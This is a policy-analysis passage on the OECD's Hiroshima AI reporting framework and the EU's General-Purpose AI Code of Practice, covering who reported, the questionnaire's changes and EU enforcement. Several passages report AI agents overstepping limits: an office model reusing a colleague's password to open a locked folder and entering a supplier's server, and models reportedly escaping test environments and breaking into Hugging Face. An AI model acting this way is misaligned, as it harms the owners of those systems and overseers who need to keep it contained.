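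The first question in the table concerns the word "unreasonable", which the G7 did not define in the code. The OECD also left it undefined and asked each organisation for its own definition. This is a sensible way to find out what companies think, but it can produce a different definition in every report.

The questionnaire goes slightly further than the code on training data, where the code leaves transparency optional. It is less demanding on testing. The OECD asks organisations how they test their systems and whether they publish the results, but it does not ask for the results themselves or for an example of a model they delayed or withheld because of a test.

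### From submission to the HAIP brand

In the first round, reporting worked as follows, according to the OECD:

1. An organisation in an eligible jurisdiction commits to the Hiroshima code. (The eligibility rule shut out organisations in several Friends Group countries.)
2. It answers every question in an online form. "Not applicable" is an acceptable answer.
3. It attests that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.
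4. The OECD secretariat checks that the jurisdiction is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links work.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full and displays the organisation's name and logo on a web page under the "HAIP brand".
6. The organisation reports again within twelve months. In the meantime, the OECD can request additional reports, or supporting information that it does not publish.

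A listing under the HAIP brand means only that an organisation has committed to the code and completed the questionnaire. The secretariat does not verify the substance of the answers. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could therefore use the listing to find their reports, but not as evidence that either supplier is safe.

The OECD can delist an organisation that misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. The last two grounds allow the OECD to penalise dishonesty. But it would probably learn of a false answer only from an employee, a customer or a journalist, and its conditions for the first round include no complaints procedure.

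### Who reported and who did not

The first deadline was 15 April 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*, 2025, a post by lawyers at the firm Covington). The OECD lists 19 reports dated up to 23 April. The Canadian company TELUS Digital followed in May, and five more organisations reported between October and December.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Organisations |
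|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 9 | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank |
| **United States** | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake research & education service |
| **Canada** | 2 | TELUS, TELUS Digital |
| **Germany** | 2 | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai |
| **Denmark** | 1 | Milestone |
| **India** | 1 | Infosys |
| **Israel** | 1 | AI21 Labs |
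| **Romania** | 1 | MGOIT |
| **South Korea** | 1 | Fayston Preparatory School |

Japan supplied more reports than any other country, so its sponsorship of the process seems to have influenced its own companies. Most of the Japanese companies that reported are telecoms operators and IT firms, and none is a leading frontier developer. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported in 2025, although all three countries belong to the G7, which commissioned the framework. South Korea's only report came from a school. Naver and Samsung, the two Korean companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, did not report.

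Of the first 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. They included model developers and cloud companies, as well as consultants and a supplier of data services.

Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in April. *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, names ten companies that pledged at the launch to join the first cycle. Nine reported in April, and the tenth, Amazon, published its report on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline.

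Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere did not report in 2025. The absence of Meta and Mistral is the most striking, since both had helped shape the questionnaire. Only eight of the 17 contributors to the questionnaire reported, even counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, as Ema and colleagues do. No Chinese developer reported, but China appears to meet none of the OECD's conditions for taking part.

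### Three studies of the reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports in an OECD study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published on 25 September. The study covers each of the seven themes and relies on what the organisations wrote about themselves.

Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, studied why companies had reported and what the experience was like. In April and May 2025 they interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations, usually those who had drafted the reports, for about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. On 3 June the researchers discussed their findings at the University of Tokyo with most of the interviewees, government officials and academics. They had also approached the other eight organisations but could not arrange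 interviews. Those eight included Anthropic and all five of the small and medium-sized organisations, so the study reflects the experience of large companies.

The broadest study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read 24 reports, all but the one from Infosys. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed companies, charities and people who had helped design the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The respondents are therefore not a representative sample of the industry.

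Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports. Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the study, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The study discloses both facts, and it is fairly blunt about the large developers' answers.

### What the organisations described

Many organisations told the OECD that they attack their own systems to find faults and use AI tools to help with testing. According to the OECD (2025), larger technology companies tended to describe more advanced methods, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models also described thresholds that trigger additional safeguards (OECD, *G7 AI transparency reporting*).

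Companies that serve consumers often publish documents about their models, but those that sell to other businesses mostly put this information in contracts. This matters for a code that relies on publicity, because a supplier can be open with its customers while the public learns very little. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early review of the first 19 reports, found that openness about training data was also inconsistent.

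The reports also suggest that companies have carried out some of the code's actions much more fully than others. Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, for instance with an on-screen notice. But apart from some large companies, few use watermarks or other technical marks of origin, which action 7 recommends where feasible.

Some of the OECD's other conclusions go beyond this evidence. It wrote that methods were becoming "increasingly sophisticated" and that investment in AI safety was growing. But it had only one round of reports and no earlier answers for comparison, so it had to rely on what the organisations chose to say about their own progress.

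Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, pointed out that organisations in the OECD's analysis also emphasised EU legislation as a guide to how they govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules even outside Europe. If this is happening here, the EU's own law, as well as its seat at the G7, may be influencing how companies apply the Hiroshima code.

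### Why the answers are hard to compare

The OECD asked organisations what practices they use to identify and evaluate risks throughout the life of an AI system. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in several paragraphs. It first describes assessment before release, for which OpenAI says it uses "a combination of methods, spanning all stages of development". It then covers red-teaming, tests for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, and the software and staff that look for misuse after release.

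Data Privacy and AI is a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. Its entire answer in its 2025 report, also titled "Data Privacy and AI", is: "We are using technical tools to identify and evaluate risks."

The consultancy points out several times that it does not develop AI, and most of its answers describe what it recommends to clients, so it would be unfair to call it careless. On watermarks, it replied that it did not use any yet and asked, "How can we find the standards?" OpenAI answered that it attaches records of origin to images and videos from several of its products. Because OpenAI was describing its own models and the consultancy was describing its advice, almost nothing in the two reports can be compared.

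Many of the other reports have the same problem. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. People who drafted reports told Ema and colleagues that they had not known which approach the OECD wanted or how much detail to give.

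A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists reports ranging from 9 pages (Data Privacy and AI) to 60 (Microsoft). Anthropic's had only ten. When asked how it measures risk, Anthropic directed readers to material it had published elsewhere. Anthropic had one of the highest scores for keeping the White House commitments, so its short report does not mean it had little to describe. But a reader who wants to compare its methods with OpenAI's has to leave the OECD's site. Anthropic can also change the linked pages at any time, and the OECD's copy of the report will not show what they contained in April 2025.

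About a third of the 24 organisations relied heavily on such links. Bogen and colleagues think that developers under intense public scrutiny, though able to give the most detailed answers, may write less in their reports and direct readers to documents they control.

Even the long answers are difficult to check. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are trying out, and few gave figures such as error rates. OpenAI, for example, reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had worked on its model GPT-4o before release. This shows how much effort went into the tests, but readers have to consult another document to learn what the testers found.

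An accurate report can also leave out what matters most. In its answer on classifying risks, OpenAI explains that models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before release, and that models at the "Critical" level need them before development continues. OpenAI submitted this answer in the same month that it added the clause about releasing risky models if a rival has already done so. The answer does not mention the clause, and none of the OECD's questions required OpenAI to disclose it.

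Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask "does your organization do X?" and so invite a general yes. They suggest more specific prompts, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who makes the decision when a risk is high. They also want organisations to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what it found. This last proposal seems the most useful, because it would help readers tell checked statements from unchecked ones without requiring the OECD to do the checking. The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026.

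### The objection to scoring

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports, along with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly, fearing that simple scores would discourage organisations from taking part.

The researchers largely accepted this. They recommend giving companies credit for openness when they publish a report and leaving audits to separate schemes. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A company that expected its report to be scored might write whatever raised the score and leave out its failures.

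The OECD later wrote of "broad agreement" that reporting should not become a competition. It may have had other conversations in mind, but Ema and colleagues attribute the objections at their meeting only to "some participants". Many attendees came from companies that a ranking would have covered. The researchers mention no charities or consumer groups at the meeting, and such groups might have taken a different view.

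The objection still holds for reports like these. SaferAI's scores for the safety frameworks depended heavily on how much each company had written, and a ranking of the 2025 reports would have had the same fault. It would also have had to compare reports about models with reports about consulting. An organisation that admitted to a gap could easily have ranked below one that wrote confidently but gave no specifics.

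However, Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with strong practices have less reason to report if readers cannot distinguish them from weaker ones, and that companies with gaps may prefer the lack of comparison. The OECD could help without ranking companies by asking a few factual questions, such as whether outsiders tested the latest model before release and how many days they had. The answers would be short and comparable, and the testers could often confirm them.

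### Whether reporting improves a company's practice

Supporters of the framework argue that it is useful even if few people read the reports, because writing one makes a company examine itself. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cites participants' accounts of the benefits as evidence that reporting builds internal capacity and coordination. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also said the work had brought departments together and clarified who was responsible for what.

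This is believable, since a company cannot answer 39 questions on security, law, research and incidents without several departments talking to each other. But the effect probably varied a lot. Some interviewees had mainly rearranged information that was already public, which probably changed little. Others had to gather new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments concerned. If reporting improved practice anywhere, it was more likely at companies like these than at developers that had already published many policies.

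Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and most of it concerns coordination. Better coordination may lead to safer systems, but none of the three studies compared a company's practices before and after it reported, or compared companies that reported with similar ones that did not. Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents who had submitted a report whether doing so had helped change their organisation's policies, but they do not give the number who answered yes.

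Companies that reported tend to do better in outside assessments, but this does not show that reporting is the cause. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, grades developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. All three had reported in 2025, Google DeepMind as part of Google. Meta came fourth, xAI seventh and Mistral last, and none of them had reported.

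The order of events suggests a different explanation. The study of the White House commitments used evidence from before the reporting framework opened, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had the four highest scores. Companies that already documented their safety work thoroughly probably found reporting easier and had less to fear from it.

Reporting might have more effect if customers used the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that Friends Group governments and large deployers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or choose partners. A government that bought AI on these terms would have a reason to read the answers closely and ask for proof of the important ones. The framework is not yet well enough known for this to happen often. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of it but did not know it in detail, and some people interviewed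 by Ema and colleagues said that even their own coworkers did not understand its purpose.

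## 2025 and 2026: the European Union puts law behind a code

Developers could ignore the OECD's questionnaire with little consequence. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but the duties it covers are legal requirements under the AI Act. Developers that sign the code can follow it to show that they meet those duties, while those that refuse must still meet them and show it in another way.

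Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

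The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code adds nothing to these legal duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of complying with them. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until Europe has technical standards for these models.

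### How independent experts drafted the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included developers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations. The experts produced three drafts before the final version and missed their original target of May 2025.

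The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the three working groups that prepared the safety and security chapter. Independent experts wrote the text and companies could comment on it, whereas government officials negotiated the Hiroshima code. The number of participants does not show whose comments changed the text.

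Many of the chapter's measures had precedents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' own documents that are relevant to each measure in the third draft. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the final chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both can be right, because a company may already follow a few of the measures without following all of them.

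### The three chapters

The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter is more specific than the Hiroshima code's "appropriate safeguards". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories may collect only web content they can lawfully access. They must obey machine-readable signals such as robots.txt, a file listing what automated collectors should leave alone on a website. They must also avoid websites that authorities have flagged for infringement and give copyright holders a contact point for complaints.

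The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

### The safety chapter step by step

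A signatory with such a model goes through seven steps:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Each later version needs a list of changes, with reasons.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights.
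3. It defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and justifies which of them are acceptable. It adds a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail.
4. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Qualified outsiders normally test the model too. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.
5. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may go on with development, release or use only once it has judged the risks acceptable.
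6. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report contains the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

These steps fill several gaps in the Hiroshima code, including the lack of thresholds and an overseer. The requirement to list changes also addresses the poorly explained revisions that Zhu found in the Seoul frameworks.

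The model described earlier misused a colleague's password in three of 200 office tasks. Under the EU code, its developer would probably have to treat this as evidence about loss of control. It would need a measurable limit for such behaviour and a safety margin, and would have to explain to the AI Office why one case in 200 was acceptable. The developer would still set the limit itself, but a regulator could read and dispute its reasoning.

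The chapter lets a developer skip outside testing if it searches early and finds no qualified testers, or if the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process. The developer also doesn't have to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

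### Incident reporting in the EU and Hiroshima codes

The two codes differ sharply on what a company should do when its model causes harm.

| | Hiroshima code | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts as an incident** | No definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
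| **Who receives the report** | Other organisations and public authorities, "as appropriate" | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| **Deadline for the first report** | None | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Later reports** | None | At least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
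| **Contents** | Not specified | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the company's response and, later, the root cause |
| **Records** | Encouraged | At least five years |

In the earlier example, the office model logged in to a supplier's server without permission. If this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have to inform the AI Office within five days under the EU code. The report would have to identify the affected party, but the code does not clearly require the developer to tell the supplier directly.

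The five days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly may report much later than one that monitors them well. To limit this delay, the code requires signatories to check outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

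AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* predicted that such reports would give regulators a real-time view of risks. But in November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, a problem that a reporting deadline does little to solve.

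### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. A more recent list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere but no Chinese developer.

The same page lists xAI separately because the company signed only the safety chapter. It therefore has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the rules would harm innovation.

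Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the text created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. The code creates no new legal duties, so the second claim is hard to support. But a company could reasonably worry that the AI Office would come to treat the code's detailed measures as the normal way to comply and expect every developer to follow them.

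The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The incentives are strong, but Meta's refusal to sign shows that a large company could decline.

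Mistral, Cohere and xAI signed at least part of the code, although they had not submitted reports in the OECD's first round. Their signatures suggest that legal backing attracts companies that publicity alone does not. However, many of the 21 signatories committed to less than it seems, because the safety chapter applies only to companies with a model that poses systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

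The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left this enforcement date unchanged. While the amendments were being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

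Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal talks with developers as the preferred first step, with these powers available if talks are not enough.

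The AI Office also has new sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier.

The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not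 published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO reports that in one case, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

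People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December) also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither company had been fined under these rules.

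A case against them would test how far the Act reaches, because the models escaped during testing, before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that they apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions. The code is closer to the Commission's reading, since signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code cannot extend the Act, so the dispute may go to court.

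Staffing is another constraint. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, whereas the chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. The New Indian Express put the office's total staff at about 125 in October.

### Small member states and countries outside the EU

Small EU countries had a formal part in approving the code. Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, so Malta has the same number of seats as Germany. The Board and the Commission assessed the finished code and confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. Members of the Friends Group have no comparable role in the Hiroshima code unless they also belong to the G7.

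A role in approving the code did not necessarily give governments a role in drafting it. In their statement, the chairs of the safety chapter credit feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, but do not mention national governments. A small state probably had its best chance to influence the wording through experts who took part in the consultation, though those experts did not represent their governments.

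Small states may have more say over how the EU applies the code. Ireland chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026 because it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. Uuk reports that the Board adopted rules at that meeting under which its members will elect a chair for two years. A small country can still become chair, but it will need other members' support. Small states can also have influence through experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, chairs the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities.

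The Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models for the whole EU, so national authorities cannot. This is mostly an advantage for a small state. Malta could hardly test frontier models alone, and the Commission can threaten to shut OpenAI out of the EU market, which would matter far more to the company than losing Malta.

The chairs hoped the safety chapter would become a starting point for global standards, but there is little sign yet that governments outside the EU have adopted it. They could easily copy its list of risks or its reporting deadlines, but to enforce them they would need their own statute and a market that developers want to keep. So far the chapter's influence abroad comes mainly through companies. Cohere, from Canada, has signed, and a developer that tests a model for the AI Office will often sell the same model elsewhere. Other governments do not receive the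 reports that developers send to the AI Office. The chairs urged the office to use what it learns from those reports in its work with other countries, while protecting trade secrets.

The EU is also seeking wider rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed this effort after the US midterm elections in November 2026, hoping that a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade.

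### Whether legal backing changes what companies do

The best evidence that the code's legal backing makes a difference is that companies have reported incidents to the AI Office and answered its first questions about safety. They risked fines if they refused, whereas the OECD can only remove a company from its list.

The law also makes some promises harder to withdraw. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause from its own framework in February 2026, but it is still a signatory of the EU code, which it cannot rewrite. Under the code, Anthropic may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code restrains it only if the AI Office is willing to challenge weak criteria.

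There is much less evidence that the code has made models safer. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, and the Act's duties had applied for almost a year. The rules could not yet lead to a fine, so the break-in was not a full test of them. But it does show that signing the code and producing documents is not enough to keep a model inside its test environment.

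Opponents argue that such rules delay products or drive companies away. The code could delay a release by eight weeks if a developer spent 20 working days looking for outside testers and another 20 on their evaluation, and did no other work on the release during that time. Smaller updates can often avoid this through the exception for models that are no riskier than earlier ones. Companies have sometimes withheld models from Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of Llama that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation, but that dispute was mainly about data protection and came before the code.

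Europe also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The New Indian Express links that delay to American export control orders. European law did not cause the delay, and a less demanding code would not have shortened it.

Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, so refusal has been less common than critics might have expected. Refusing to sign also brings limited benefits, because Meta still has the same legal duties as its competitors. Political pressure may be a greater threat to the rules. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would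 probably set the tone for years.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including test results and the amount of computing power used. The AI Office already has the legal power to demand access to a model, but it needs enough skilled staff to use that power.

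## 2026: the revised questionnaire and its first 31 reports

While the European Commission was preparing to enforce the AI Act, the OECD was making its questionnaire easier to answer. It launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under France's presidency. The OECD had first tested this version with organisations from seven countries, including companies that only use AI (OECD, 2026). Companies also helped write it, as they had with the first version. Microsoft worked in the informal task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia.

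### What the OECD changed

The revised questionnaire keeps the same seven themes, which still cover all eleven actions of the Hiroshima code. The main changes correspond closely to the faults of the 2025 reports.

| Fault in the first version | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Developers, deployers and consultants answered the same questions in incompatible ways | Labels show which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers |
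| Free-text answers were hard to compare or count | Several questions combine boxes to tick with space for text |
| No question mentioned AI agents | Organisations describe the risks of agents and how they control them |
| Some small organisations did not know which methods or standards to use | Links lead to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics, to which organisations can add their own |

An application developer builds a product on a model, often someone else's. In 2025, such a company faced the same 39 questions as OpenAI, including one about protecting unreleased model weights. The new labels should spare it some of these questions, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* still recommends the whole first section, on identifying and evaluating risks, to all three groups.

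The tick-boxes make a bigger difference. In the first version, the OECD asked how an organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and left a blank space for the answer. The revised version drops that phrase and offers a list of practices to tick, beginning with an internal taxonomy, meaning a company's own list of risk types. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) explains that readers can now see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the change is also meant to attract smaller organisations.

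The change also had a drawback, because the old wording had at least prompted companies to explain which risks they considered unreasonable. A tick next to "taxonomy" is easier to count than a good written answer but gives readers less information. Critics of the first version had complained that its questions invited a general yes, and companies can still give one by ticking a box without adding any text.

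The catalogue is a small but practical addition. The German consultancy that asked in its 2025 report where to find watermarking standards can now consult the catalogue.

### Who reported and who had only pledged to

At the launch, the OECD published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0. Japan's communications ministry put the total at 57. By 30 November 2026, only about 20 of the organisations on the OECD's list, a little over a third, appeared in its register of version 2.0 reports.

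The register had 35 new reports by then, because other organisations had reported without pledging. Thirty-one date from June to September, and the other four from November. About half of the 31 came from organisations that had also reported in 2025.

French organisations filed nine of the first 31 reports in 2026, after filing none in 2025. They were followed by Japan with seven, the United States with six and Canada with four. Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea had one each. Japan had led the first round after sponsoring the process, and France led the second while it held the G7 presidency, so a government that takes up the framework seems able to get companies at home to take part. Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America again had no reports.

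France had less success with its leading developer, Mistral, which had pledged to report but had not done so by the end of November. France's nine reports came from organisations such as RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and the freelancing platform Malt.

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes | No | Yes |
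| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Google** | Yes | Apparently | Apparently |
| **Cohere** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Amazon** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Mistral** | No | Yes | No |
| **Meta** | No | No | No |
| **xAI** | No | No | No |

Cohere is the only company in the table that reported for the first time in 2026. Otherwise the revision has hardly changed which leading developers take part. This isn't surprising, since Meta and xAI have probably stayed away for reasons other than the length of the form.

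The effort involved is also a weak excuse for companies that already follow the EU's rules. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, OECD, 2026) describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 concern requirements that the EU regime also covers. Of those, 58 percent align strongly or partly, which is slightly under half of all the questions. Mistral and Amazon have signed the EU code, so they should have some of the material ready. Publishing it would be useful because much of what companies give the AI Office stays confidential. But a company can't use its OECD report to show that it meets EU law, since the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

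The OECD has been lenient about deadlines. It required yearly reports in the FAQ for the pilot, but by the launch it was inviting organisations to update their reports. By the end of November, at least nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report, and their old reports were still in the register.

The OECD has also moved the cut-off for its next analysis. In July 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gave the date as 1 September 2026. By November it was 15 January 2027. The slow response to the pledges probably contributed to the change. The later date gives Amazon and Mistral another chance to be included, but it also delays a fuller study of the new reports until at least 2027.

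### What organisations reported about AI agents

The clearest results so far concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often using other software. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026), by Russo and Choi, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. The scale ranges from a handful of agents for internal research to agent features across thousands of product releases.

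| What the organisation described | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific ways to identify the risks of agents | 20 |
| How it covers agents in managing risk throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system as well as the model | 8 |

The last row is the most important. An assessment of the whole system covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to and the work it supports. Organisations do this in ways such as reviewing the system's design or working through how an attacker might exploit it.

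The office model in the earlier example used a colleague's password from an old email to open a locked folder. A test of the model alone, with no mailbox and no folders, could not have produced that behaviour. The danger came from combining a persistent model with access to emails containing passwords. A company that assessed the whole system might have removed the passwords or blocked the mailbox without changing the model.

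So it is a concern that 18 of the 26 organisations did not describe such an assessment, and that six described no specific way of identifying agents' risks. Some may do this work without reporting it. The OECD doesn't check the answers, so the eight that described an assessment may also do less than they reported.

Size does not seem to be the main obstacle. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, reported checking what each AI tool "could do without human action" and which other tools and connections it could reach. A small firm with five AI tools can do this in an afternoon. A company with agents in thousands of releases needs a standing process, which is much harder to build and much harder for an outsider to judge.

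The totals also combine very different organisations. Six described no way to identify agents' risks, which is a minor finding if all six are consultancies with one chatbot each but an alarming one if any is a frontier developer. Russo and Choi's headline figures do not show which is the case, although readers can look up each company's report in the register.

### Anthropic's reports under the two versions

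Anthropic reported under both versions and is a good test of the new format because it wrote so little the first time. In its April 2025 report, 33 of the 39 answers do little more than refer to Anthropic's web pages.

The other six answers contain some information of their own, though one is just the word "yes". Anthropic wrote that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, when they join. It also mentioned an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

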